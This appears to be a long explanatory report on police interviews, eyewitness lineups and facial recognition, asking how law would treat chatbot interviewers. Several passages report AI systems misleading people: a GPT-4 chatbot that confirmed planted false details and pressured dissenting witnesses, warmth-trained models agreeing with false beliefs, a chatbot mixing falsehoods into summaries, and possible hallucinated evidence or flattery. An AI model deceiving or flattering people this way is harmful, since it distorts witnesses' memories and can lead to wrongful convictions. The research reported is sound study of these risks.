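Viewers do not always recognise coercion on a recording. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues filmed mock interrogations from different angles. People who saw only the suspect judged the questioning less coercive than people who could see the interrogator. The angle also affected trial judges. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend showing the suspect and interrogator equally. Even that may not be enough. Christopher Tapp spent 20 years in prison in Idaho for a murder he did not commit, although police had recorded the lie-detector sessions that led to his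 confession.

The largest gap is conversation before the recording starts. Most American mandates cover only custodial interrogation, so an officer can tell a suspect at the station that he is free to leave and then question him unrecorded. If the officer reveals details of the crime then, the suspect may repeat them on camera as if he had always known them. In England and Wales, the duty to caution a suspect depends on whether police have grounds to suspect him, which closes part of this gap. The officer must also put to him any significant earlier statement at the start of the recorded interview. Both rules depend on officers being honest about what happened off the recording.

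### From accusation to open questions

England and Wales introduced the PEACE model of police interviewing in 1992, after the wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six in terrorist bombing cases. The name stands for its five stages: preparation and planning; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closure; and evaluation. The interviewer aims to get accurate information, whether or not it includes a confession. The interviewer explains the interview's purpose, lets the suspect give an account, and only then tests that account against the evidence.

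The model still allows firm questioning. If police in the street robbery have footage of a suspect cycling away from the scene, an interviewer could ask where he was that evening and how he travelled before mentioning the footage. Kassin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which withholding evidence at first led guilty suspects to contradict it more often but made almost no difference to innocent ones. Another meta-analysis found that the odds of a false confession were about four times higher when interrogators presented false evidence than when they only gathered information. English officers confronted suspects less after PEACE was introduced, though Milne and a colleague still found serious weaknesses in their interviewing in 2001.

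Norway, Australia and New Zealand also use PEACE as their standard. In the United States, a large training company dropped the Reid technique in 2017, and federal training has shifted towards research-based methods, but many detectives still prefer accusatory questioning.

The Méndez Principles (2021) call for the same change internationally. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture, who called for a universal standard for interviews. Under the six principles, which are not binding, states should base interviewing on science, law and ethics, and use it to gather reliable information with legal safeguards throughout. They should also address the interviewee's vulnerabilities, train interviewers, hold institutions accountable and put the principles into national law and practice. A chatbot could follow the recommended questioning style, but people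 and institutions would still have to answer for an abusive interview.

### AI in suspect interviews so far

There appears to be no public report of a police force in the United States or in England and Wales letting a chatbot question a suspect openly and on its own. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* describes American police uses of AI such as crime prediction, digital forensics, report drafting and gunshot detection, none of which involves questioning suspects. Police in England and Wales may be more cautious for now. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that forces were told in October 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

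In *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper* (2024), an LLM simulated police interviews by generating dialogues between an officer and a suspect, using questioning techniques from research on real interrogations. No real suspect took part, so the simulation cannot show how a frightened or confused person would respond.

Two other kinds of software, those that suggest questions during an interview and those that train officers, raise fewer legal problems. The officer still asks each suggested question and can reject a bad one, although he may trust the software too readily. For training, Milne and May name EchoMind and Innsikt, avatars with which officers can practise interviewing. No suspect is present to be misled during training, but a mistake could teach an officer a bad habit.

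### Would *Miranda* apply to a chatbot?

*Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires American police to warn a suspect of the rights to silence and to a lawyer before interrogating him in custody. If they do not, prosecutors generally cannot use his answers as proof of guilt. A chatbot interview would therefore need warnings if the suspect was in custody and the chatbot's messages counted as interrogation.

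In *Rhode Island v. Innis* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that interrogation includes direct questions and any words or actions that police should know are reasonably likely to draw an incriminating response. Police had arrested Thomas Innis over a shotgun robbery, and he had asked for a lawyer. On the drive to the station, one officer remarked to another that a child from a nearby school for disabled children might find the gun. Innis interrupted and led them to it. The Court held that the officers' remarks were not interrogation.

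A chatbot that asked a man in a cell where he was on the night of the robbery would be questioning him directly. *Miranda* would probably apply, even if prosecutors argued that the decision covers only questioning by law enforcement officers. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the Supreme Court found it immaterial that a court-appointed psychiatrist, rather than a police officer, had questioned the defendant. The *Miranda* court was worried about the pressure of being isolated and in police control, and a suspect locked in a room with a police tablet faces the same pressure.

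An unplanned question would be harder to classify. Suppose a jail uses a chatbot to ask for names, addresses and medical needs, which courts treat as routine booking questions that need no warning. A prisoner mentions that his hand hurts, and the chatbot asks whether he hit someone, a question nobody at the jail wrote. Under *Innis*, though, the test is what police should have known, and a jail that lets an LLM compose its own follow-up questions has reason to expect some of them to go beyond routine booking.

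Whether the suspect is in custody may matter more in practice. Police could send a suspect a link and have a chatbot interview him at home on his phone. He would be free to close the page, so *Miranda* would probably not apply, and neither would most state recording mandates. The chatbot would keep a text log, but that would not satisfy a rule like Hawaii's, which requires both video and audio. Nobody could tell from the log whether someone else was telling the suspect what to type.

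If warnings are necessary, software might deliver them more consistently than officers do. Kassin and colleagues cite research that found more than 900 differently worded *Miranda* warnings, ranging from 21 to 231 words. Recognising when a suspect wants to stop is harder. Suspects must expressly claim their right to silence, and "I might want a lawyer" does not legally count as asking for one, although 62% of people in one study thought it did. A police force could avoid the problem by programming the chatbot to stop at any mention of a lawyer. But innocent people are especially likely to give up their rights. In a mock-theft experiment, 81% of innocent participants signed a waiver, compared with 36% of guilty ones. The innocent participants signed mostly because they thought they had nothing to hide.

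### AI personas and undercover questioning

The rules change if the suspect does not know he is talking to the police. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), police placed an undercover agent in a jail with Lloyd Perkins, who was held on an unrelated charge. The agent asked Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone, and Perkins described a murder. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not have to give *Miranda* warnings, because a prisoner who thinks he is talking to a fellow inmate does not feel pressure from the police.

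The same reasoning would probably cover an AI persona posing as a fellow inmate or an online friend. Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reports on a company that already markets such personas to police departments across the United States. If the target is at home, he is not in custody, so *Miranda* would not apply even without *Perkins*.

Other limits would remain. Once prosecutors have formally charged someone, *Massiah v. United States* (1964) bars government agents from deliberately drawing out statements about that charge without the person's lawyer present. A confession must also be voluntary. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court found a confession coerced because a prison informant had offered protection from violent inmates in exchange for the truth. A persona could make a similar offer without being instructed to. Police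 could also run hundreds of personas at once, many more than the undercover officers they could send, so a rule about one agent in one jail would have much wider effects.

English courts are stricter about undercover questioning. In *R v Christou* (1992), the Court of Appeal accepted evidence from a fake jewellery shop that police set up to catch people selling stolen goods, but warned that officers must not adopt a disguise to ask questions about an offence without following the PACE code. An AI persona that pressed a suspect for a confession would risk breaking that rule.

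### The caution and fitness for interview under PACE

Under Code C of PACE, police must caution a person before questioning them about an offence they have grounds to suspect that person committed. The code defines an interview by the purpose of the questions, so using a chatbot to ask them would not in itself avoid the rules. But the code assigns the duties around an interview to people. For example, each interviewer must identify themselves, and the person who gives the caution should explain it if the suspect does not seem to understand.

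In *Do robots have the right to remain silent*, Sampson suggests an AI assistant that would make sure suspects receive the caution correctly, at the right time and in any language. This could help, since a study of English interviews with young suspects found officers rushing the caution and sometimes explaining it wrongly. An officer could use such an assistant and still conduct the interview.

A chatbot that also asked the questions would create a problem specific to England and Wales. Police caution suspects that silence may harm their defence. Section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a court draw conclusions from a suspect's silence if a constable, or another person with a duty to investigate offences, questioned him. A chatbot is neither, so the defence could argue that the court should draw no conclusions from his failure to answer it.

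Before police question a detained suspect, the custody officer must also establish that the suspect is fit for interview. This officer, normally a sergeant who is independent of the investigation, considers whether the suspect can understand the questions and what the answers might lead to, and consults health professionals if necessary. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* describes the case of Sandra Hemme, who spent 43 years in prison in Missouri because of false confessions she gave at a psychiatric hospital while heavily medicated and in severe pain. A chatbot reading typed answers could easily miss signs that a suspect is unfit, and a suspect's condition can worsen during the interview.

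Suspects under 18 and vulnerable adults must also have an "appropriate adult", someone independent of the police who looks after their interests and helps them communicate. As the code stands, then, a force could use a chatbot to ask questions under an officer's supervision, but could not hand the whole process over to it.

### May a chatbot deceive a suspect?

American law allows police a good deal of deception. Brickey (2026) points out in *Police And AI* that *Miranda* does not forbid police from lying to suspects. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court admitted a confession even though police had falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. Judges look at all the circumstances to decide whether a confession was voluntary. Ten states, starting with Illinois and Oregon in 2021, have restricted police lying to minors.

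Some American courts exclude confessions that police obtained with fabricated evidence. A Florida appeals court did so in *State v. Cayward* (1989) because police had shown the suspect fake laboratory reports, and a New Jersey court did so in *State v. Patton* (2003) because police had used a fake recording of a witness. Generative AI makes such fakes easy to produce. In an experiment, Nash and Wade showed participants doctored video that appeared to show them stealing money during a gambling task, and all of them confessed.

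Police in England and Wales have much less freedom to deceive suspects. In *R v Mason* (1987), officers had falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found the suspect's fingerprint on a bottle used in an arson attack. The Court of Appeal quashed the suspect's conviction. If a force there instructed a chatbot to invent evidence, a court would probably exclude any resulting confession.

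A chatbot can also give a suspect false information by accident. It might hallucinate a fingerprint match or confuse two witnesses in the case file. Kassin and colleagues note that false evidence affects a suspect the same way whether or not the investigator believes it. Sycophancy could also do harm. If the chatbot told an innocent suspect that anyone in his place would have lashed out, he might take that as a hint that he would be treated leniently if he confessed.

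The two legal systems would probably treat such a mistake differently. Under section 76 of PACE, a court must exclude a confession unless the prosecution proves that it did not result from oppression or from anything said or done that was likely to make it unreliable. Nobody has to have intended that effect, so the section could readily apply to a hallucination. In the United States, *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986) held that a confession is involuntary under the federal Constitution only if the police acted coercively. Prosecutors could argue that no officer meant to mislead the suspect, and the defence would reply that the police chose the chatbot and used it to question him.

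The chatbot can be misled too. The Intercept (2026) describes a user who accused ChatGPT of hacking into his email. He used two police tactics, making false claims about the evidence and offering to draft the confession himself. He eventually found wording that ChatGPT would endorse, although it could not have done what he described. A guilty suspect could make similar false claims to a chatbot interviewer, which might then accept a false alibi.

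Giving a chatbot access to the case file has both benefits and risks. If the file includes the bicycle footage, the chatbot can withhold that detail while testing the suspect's story, as a good PEACE interviewer would. But it can also reveal the footage in a poorly worded question, and the suspect may then repeat the detail in a false confession. Withholding the file from the chatbot would prevent this leak but leave it unable to use the evidence to challenge a lie. Police could limit the chatbot to taking the suspect's first free account and have an officer ask about the evidence.

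## How were identification lineups reformed, and how does facial recognition affect them?

Once police have a suspect for the street robbery, they can use a lineup to check whether the woman recognises him. They show her the suspect along with several fillers, who are people they know to be innocent. If she picks a filler, the police know she is wrong, but if she picks the suspect, nobody can tell whether she recognised the robber or made a mistake.

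American lineups usually have six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges. British police typically show nine faces. Officers who catch someone near the scene may instead hold a showup, in which the witness sees that person alone. Witnesses make more mistaken identifications in showups than in lineups, partly because they can tell whom the police suspect.

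Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, cites field studies of 6,734 lineups in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time. According to the National Academies, mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict about 70% of the Americans whom DNA testing later cleared.

Uriah Courtney was wrongly convicted after a photo lineup. A stranger had dragged a 16-year-old into roadside bushes and sexually assaulted her, and a passing driver saw the attacker's face. Both witnesses described a brown-haired white man of about 25 with a goatee. Three of the five other men in the lineup had no facial hair, and none had a goatee as noticeable as Courtney's. The officer showing the photographs knew which one was Courtney. The victim called his photograph "most similar", said she was not sure and put her confidence at 60%. At the trial she said, "I will never forget what he looks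 like." Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA from her clothing excluded him and matched a man who lived near the scene.

### The reforms and the reasons for them

Psychologists have proposed remedies for most of what went wrong in that case. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review of the science for police and courts, endorsed several of them. In 2020 Gary Wells and five other researchers, working for the American Psychology-Law Society, expanded an earlier list of recommendations from four to nine.

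One of the additions is that, before any lineup, police should have evidence that this particular person committed this particular crime, and should write it down. Putting an innocent suspect in a lineup exposes them to the risk of being misidentified, for no benefit. American law does not stop police from including someone on a hunch. In a survey cited by the National Academies, a significant fraction of agencies believed they needed little more than a hunch, or nothing at all.

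The fillers should match the witness's description. If she said that the robber had red hair and a goatee, everyone in the lineup needs both, or she can find the suspect by elimination. The fillers don't have to resemble the suspect in other ways. In a laboratory study by Colloff and colleagues, witnesses did best when the fillers fitted the description but otherwise looked unlike the suspect. If every filler also has the robber's blue eyes, a witness who remembers his eye color can't use it to pick him out.

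Before showing any faces, the officer should tell the witness that the culprit may or may not be among them and that the investigation will continue either way. Otherwise she may assume that the police have caught him and that her job is to find the best match.

Blind administration means the officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is. An officer who knows may unintentionally glance at the suspect's photograph or lean forward when the witness reaches it. Some police forces object that they cannot spare a second officer. The National Research Council suggests letting a computer present the photographs, or putting them in numbered folders and shuffling the folders.

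The officer should then ask how sure the witness is and record her exact words before anybody comments on her choice. A video of the whole procedure lets a court check what each person said, how long the witness took and who else was in the room. Recording costs money. Some witnesses are afraid to show their faces on video, but the camera can be placed to protect them.

Police should also avoid showing the same suspect to the same witness twice. The first viewing makes the suspect's face familiar, and the witness may mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. Seeing a mugshot beforehand has the same effect, so a court needs to know about every previous identification procedure.

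### Confirming feedback

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to pick him from a set of photographs. He was not in the set, so all 352 witnesses who made a choice were wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Those who heard the praise remembered being more certain when they chose. They also reported a better view of the gunman and a clearer memory of him, although everyone had watched the same video.

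Feedback had a smaller effect on witnesses who had already thought about how certain they were, which is a good reason to record confidence first. In a 2002 experiment with 245 people, Bradfield, Wells and Olson found that praise raised the certainty of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. The correlation between certainty and accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.37, so certainty became a poorer guide to who was right.

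Feedback also affects real witnesses. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* covers 134 witnesses to real crimes who attended lineups at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. They answered questions about their memory before and after staff told them whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Their answers before the feedback helped distinguish witnesses who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, and feedback risks obscuring that difference. Praise from a chatbot could also act as confirming feedback.

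### What a witness's first statement of confidence can show

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Wixted and Wells concluded that a witness's confidence is informative only when the witness first makes the identification. Researchers had earlier warned courts against relying on confidence at all, but Wixted and Wells argued that the mistake was measuring it too late. Even at the first identification, high confidence implies high accuracy only under what they call pristine conditions, such as a lineup with only one suspect and an administrator who doesn't know which person that is. Low confidence signals a high risk of error under any conditions. The jury in Courtney's case should therefore have given great weight to the victim's "not sure".

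Critics reply that courts can rarely establish whether the conditions in a real case were pristine. The objection is strongest where police made no video. Witnesses also differ in their ability to recognise faces. In a laboratory study by Dodson and colleagues, confident identifications were far more likely to be wrong if the witness scored poorly on a face recognition test. A court also cannot tell from a witness's confidence whether she had already seen the suspect's photograph online.

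### All at once or one at a time

In the 1980s, Lindsay and Wells suspected that witnesses who see all the faces together choose whichever looks most like the culprit. They proposed a sequential lineup, in which the witness sees one face at a time and compares each with her memory. It did better in early experiments, and many police forces switched to it.

Those experiments relied on the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, which can mislead. Suppose witnesses who see six faces together pick a guilty suspect 50% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, a ratio of five to one. If sequential viewing made them more cautious, the figures might fall to 36% and 6%, a ratio of six to one. The ratio would be higher, but the witnesses might only be choosing less often, without being any better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

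Later researchers separated the two effects using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which compares the formats at different levels of caution. In 2014 the National Research Council considered the dispute unresolved. The National Academies now find a small but consistent advantage for showing the faces together. That result comes mostly from laboratory studies, and a legislature that mainly wants to protect innocent suspects could still reasonably prefer a format that makes witnesses more cautious. The nine recommendations of 2020 do not include a choice of format.

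### How American courts judge an identification

In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an identification made from a single photograph. An undercover officer had bought heroin from a man in a doorway in Connecticut, and he later identified the seller from a photograph a colleague had left on his desk. The Court held that a judge may admit an identification from an unnecessarily suggestive police procedure if the identification is reliable. The judge considers five factors: how well the witness could see the culprit, how closely they paid attention, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were at the identification, and how much time passed between the crime and the identification.

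Suggestion can inflate the reliability factors that courts weigh against it. A judge usually learns about a witness's view, attention and certainty from the witness, and Wells and Bradfield showed that one sentence of praise can make such reports more favourable. An officer who says "Good" after a lineup may therefore make the identification easier to admit. The National Research Council criticised the Supreme Court's test for treating confidence as independent evidence of reliability. Judges can reduce the problem without changing the test, since the Court did not say how much weight each factor deserves.

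In *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey replaced the test. A witness to a killing had narrowed a set of photographs to two but was not sure of either. The investigators on the case then came in and urged him to focus, and he picked Larry Henderson. After a court-appointed judge reviewed the research, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a defendant with some evidence of suggestion can get a pretrial hearing. The prosecution must then offer proof that the identification is reliable, and the judge considers both the police procedure and the conditions at the scene. To have the identification excluded, the defendant must still prove a very substantial likelihood of misidentification. This is much harder on defendants than the state's taint hearing for children's testimony, where the prosecution has to prove reliability.

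The court expected most identifications to reach the jury, so it also ordered fuller instructions to jurors about memory. According to the National Academies, several of the newer instructions do little to help jurors tell a reliable identification from an unreliable one. More pointed warnings about a witness's confidence in the courtroom may work better. Massachusetts and Connecticut go further and restrict first-time identifications in court, where it is obvious who is on trial.

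The federal due process rule applies only when police arranged the suggestive circumstances. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), a woman looked out of her apartment window and identified a man whom police had detained nearby. The Supreme Court held that due process did not require a judge to check the reliability of her identification, because police had not arranged the encounter. It left challenges to reliability to cross-examination, expert witnesses and state evidence law. The same reasoning would apply to a robbery victim who searches for her attacker on social media and finds a lookalike. New Jersey allows a hearing in such cases if the circumstances were suggestive enough, even if police did not arrange them (*State v. Chen*, 2011).

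England and Wales regulate the procedure more directly through Code D of PACE, which requires that an officer not involved in the investigation run it and that the witness be told the culprit may not be present. That officer may still know who the suspect is, so the procedure is not necessarily blind. When a case depends on a disputed identification, *R v Turnbull* (1977) requires the judge to warn the jury about the danger of mistakes and to stop the trial if the identification is poor and nothing else supports it.

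### How widely American police follow the reforms

Many states now have statutes on lineups, and the US Justice Department and the International Association of Chiefs of Police both recommend blind administration. As late as 2013, nearly two-thirds of agencies in a Police Executive Research Forum survey had no written policy on photo lineups. A year later, the National Research Council found that efforts to improve were uneven and often fell short for lack of training and standard procedures.

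A written policy also does not show whether officers follow it. Nobody knows how many identification procedures American police conduct each year, although one estimate puts the number of cases in the tens of thousands. There is therefore no good way to calculate how many procedures follow the rules.

### How a face search undermines a lineup

Police start with an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Facial recognition software converts the image into a numerical description, compares it with the faces in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. A human examiner usually chooses one as a lead.

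A facial recognition search that led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff returned 73 candidates, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported her lawsuit. Several years earlier, the database held more than five million arrest photographs. If the culprit had never been arrested in Michigan, every candidate was wrong. Examiners also make errors. In a test that Fitzgerald cites, novices were wrong 19% of the time when judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Professionals who reviewed up to ten faces a day did no better, at 24%, while those who reviewed more than fifty had an error rate of 10%.

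A lineup is badly suited to catching false matches from a face search. Fitzgerald compares a face search with a fingerprint search. If police wrongly suspect a man because of a fingerprint, he will probably look nothing like the culprit, so a witness has a fair chance of rejecting him. But a face search puts an innocent man in the lineup because he looks like the culprit.

As a hypothetical example of how much this matters, suppose that police hold 100 lineups, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time, and that 60% of witnesses still pick someone when the suspect is innocent. In a fair lineup of six, they spread those picks evenly, so 10% of witnesses choose the innocent suspect. If he looks much more like the culprit than the fillers do, he might attract half the picks, so 30% of witnesses would choose him.

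| Evidence before the lineup | Innocent suspect's appearance | Guilty suspects in 100 lineups | Correct picks of the suspect | Mistaken picks of the suspect | Share of suspect picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Ordinary | 80 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Strong | Lookalike | 80 | 40 | 6 | 13% |
| Weak | Ordinary | 40 | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| Weak | Lookalike | 40 | 20 | 18 | 47% |

The bottom row applies to a lineup based only on a face search. The suspect has a 40% chance of being guilty before the lineup, and the witness's pick raises it only to 53%. An investigator may feel much surer than that because the pick seems to confirm the software's match, but both are based on the same resemblance.

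The share of suspects who are guilty varies between police forces, but 40% is not an absurd assumption. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* explains how researchers estimate this share from the numbers of suspects and fillers that witnesses pick at each level of confidence. Their model correctly estimated a share of 50% from laboratory data. This kind of model gave an estimate of about 35% for police lineups in Houston.

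Stronger evidence beforehand moves police from the bottom row to the second. This is a large improvement, but the resemblance remains. Software could also find fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. The National Academies warn that fillers from very large databases tend to resemble the suspect too closely, which leads witnesses to pick more fillers and reduces accuracy. Fillers created by an image generator would raise the same question of how similar they should be.

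Sketches create a similar risk, because police who look for someone resembling a sketch will also find lookalikes. To make a lifelike face, an image generator would have to add features the witness never mentioned. If she saw the picture, she might remember those features as the robber's, so police should at least keep it from her until after the lineup.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

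Detroit police investigating a shoplifting case ran a facial recognition search on a poor-quality security image. The search led them to an expired driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security guard who had not witnessed the theft then picked him from a set of six photographs. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes the arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match.

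Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who wrote an expert report for Williams's lawsuit, thought it highly probable that he looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. The software had chosen him from millions of photographs, while a detective had picked the fillers from a saved collection.

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city did not admit liability. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the new police rules:

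- Police may search for a face only from a still image, and only when investigating a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect. A face-search lead is not enough.
- The lineup may not include an image that came from the face search, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person.
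- The officer running the lineup must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a lineup identification.
- If charges follow, prosecutors must receive a report on the quality of the original image, any edits to it, and the dates of other photographs of the same person in the database.

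Several of these rules would have protected Williams. Police could not have run the facial recognition search for shoplifting, and the guard could not have taken part in the lineup. The requirement for independent evidence matters more than the ban on using the image from the search, since a different photograph of the same man would still show a lookalike. Detroit also requires police to show photographs one at a time, although the newer research favours showing them together.

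The city had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face-search leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. These measures are stronger than the usual warning that a face match is only a lead. In a letter about the state police's policy, the ACLU of Maryland points out that police had received such warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests and made the arrests anyway.

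### Newer cases and the problem of disclosure

Similar arrests have continued elsewhere. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search and a photo lineup, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Fitzgerald describes another case, reported in February 2026, in which a search wrongly matched an image to Beau Burgess and an eyewitness then picked him from a set of photographs.

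The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for face examiners, published draft advice, with comments open until May 2026. Under the draft, investigators should not arrest someone on a face-search lead alone, or rely on an eyewitness identification as the only corroboration. The advice matches Detroit's rule, but because it is a guideline, a wrongly arrested person would have no court order to enforce.

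A defendant also has to know about the search to challenge the lineup. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used facial recognition. Without that information, a lineup built around a lookalike can seem proper. *Manson* may even favour the prosecution, because an innocent lookalike will fit the witness's earlier description. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the face search. It reasoned that if the search had produced the wrong man, the witness could not have chosen the real culprit.

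## What does a chatbot interviewer do to a witness's memory?

A chatbot interviewer can help a witness remember more, or it can create false memories. In one experiment, an LLM chatbot more than tripled people's false memories of a robbery. In another, people who described a robbery to a simpler chatbot soon after it happened recalled almost 50% more after a week than people who had given no early account. The two chatbots differed mainly in how they responded to answers.

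Suppose the victim of the street robbery types that she thinks the man had a knife. A scripted chatbot moves on to its next question regardless. A reinforcing chatbot tells her that a knife fits the evidence. An open-question chatbot asks her to say more about the knife. Researchers have tested all three designs, but none of the main experiments compared all three.

### A chatbot that agreed with wrong answers

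Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 online volunteers a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. The volunteers then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. Of the four groups of 50, one was not interviewed, and another answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey. The other two answered the same questions from chatbots, which the researchers introduced as AI police chatbots. One chatbot was scripted, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to comment on each answer.

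Five of the 25 questions contained something false. One was about a security camera outside the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. When a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot said this was correct and repeated the detail about the car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

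The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it was true or matched the planted falsehood, and otherwise to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and added that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

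Everyone then rated how sure they were that they had seen various things, including the five false details. Most of them did so again a week later.

| Interviewer | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcing LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of the five false details, not of participants. Participants in the LLM group accepted an average of 1.8 of the five, compared with 0.5 in the group without an interviewer.

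A week later, the LLM group's rate of false memories had not changed. The rate in the group without an interviewer had almost doubled, which narrowed the gap from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test may have caused some of that rise, because it asked everyone about details like the tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also scored confidence in false memories from 0 to 3. On the first day, the LLM group averaged 1.02 and the group without an interviewer averaged 0.48. The survey and scripted chatbot groups fell in between and did not differ significantly from the LLM group. After a week, the LLM group averaged 1.12, significantly higher than both the scripted chatbot group's 0.79 and the no-interviewer group's 0.68. Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups. The false-memory scores partly measure how common false memories were, because any false memory that counted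 scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros for people who had none.

### What the comparison isolates

In the survey, misleading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories, which is the ordinary misinformation effect. Asking the same questions in a chat window with a police label added another five percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance, though groups of 50 could also miss a small effect. The LLM's comments added almost ten more points, which was a statistically significant difference.

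So the extra harm came from the feedback, and chatting with a machine did little or nothing by itself. The feedback combined confirmation, repetition of the false detail, invented additions, and pressure on anyone who disagreed. Because the LLM group received all four, the experiment cannot show which did the most damage.

The experiment also had no human interviewer who gave the same feedback and no LLM with neutral instructions, so it does not show that an LLM is worse than a bad human interviewer. An officer who told a witness that most people had seen the tattoo might do as much harm or more. Wells and Bradfield had already shown how much one sentence of praise can increase a mistaken witness's certainty. An LLM, however, can tailor its praise to each answer and question many witnesses at once.

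### Could this happen without such instructions?

The experiment is close to a worst case, because no sensible police force would tell a chatbot to confirm false details. But chatbots tend to agree with users without being told to, and making them sound warmer can strengthen that tendency. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) describes a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. A police force might well want a chatbot that talks to victims to sound warm.

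The Oxford researchers tested the models' answers, not anyone's memory. Milne and May's ongoing research on sycophantic systems and recall is closer to a police interview. They have not given figures, so nobody outside the project can yet judge the size of the effect or compare it with that of Chan and colleagues' chatbot.

A chatbot could also plant a false detail without praising anyone. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the robbery experiment, gave 180 people an article and tested whether a later conversation about it could distort their memory of it. Some participants discussed the article with either an honest chatbot or one that mixed falsehoods into accurate points. Others read an honest or a misleading summary, and a control group did neither.

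The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, and people who talked to it remembered the fewest true points. The misleading summary produced fewer false memories, and Hedrih (2026) notes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that its effect was small enough to be due to chance. The honest chatbot is the more useful comparison for police, because discussing a text with an LLM did not produce the same harm when the LLM kept to the facts.

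People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in what they recalled. But in the robbery experiment, the reinforcing chatbot left people more confident in false memories, perhaps because it kept telling them they were right. A court therefore could not rely on a witness's hesitation to tell whether a chatbot had misled them. Participants in the misleading-chatbot experiment had read about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting and answered questions soon afterwards, so their answers provide little evidence about lasting memories of a crime.

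A police chatbot could also show a witness pictures. In a third experiment by the same group, summarised by the MIT Media Lab, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same images or altered versions. People who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. A chatbot that showed the robbery victim an "enhanced" still from a street camera could also create false memories.

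### An early account to a scripted chatbot

In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot designed to take a witness's initial account. They based it on guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of two people robbing a corner shop. Within ten minutes, a third of them typed an account to ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and a third gave none. A week later the same interviewer questioned all of them in depth.

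| Initial account | Correct items | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.87 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.63 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.73 | 85.2% |

An "error" here is a wrong description of something in the film, such as calling a brown jacket black. An invented detail is something that was not in the film.

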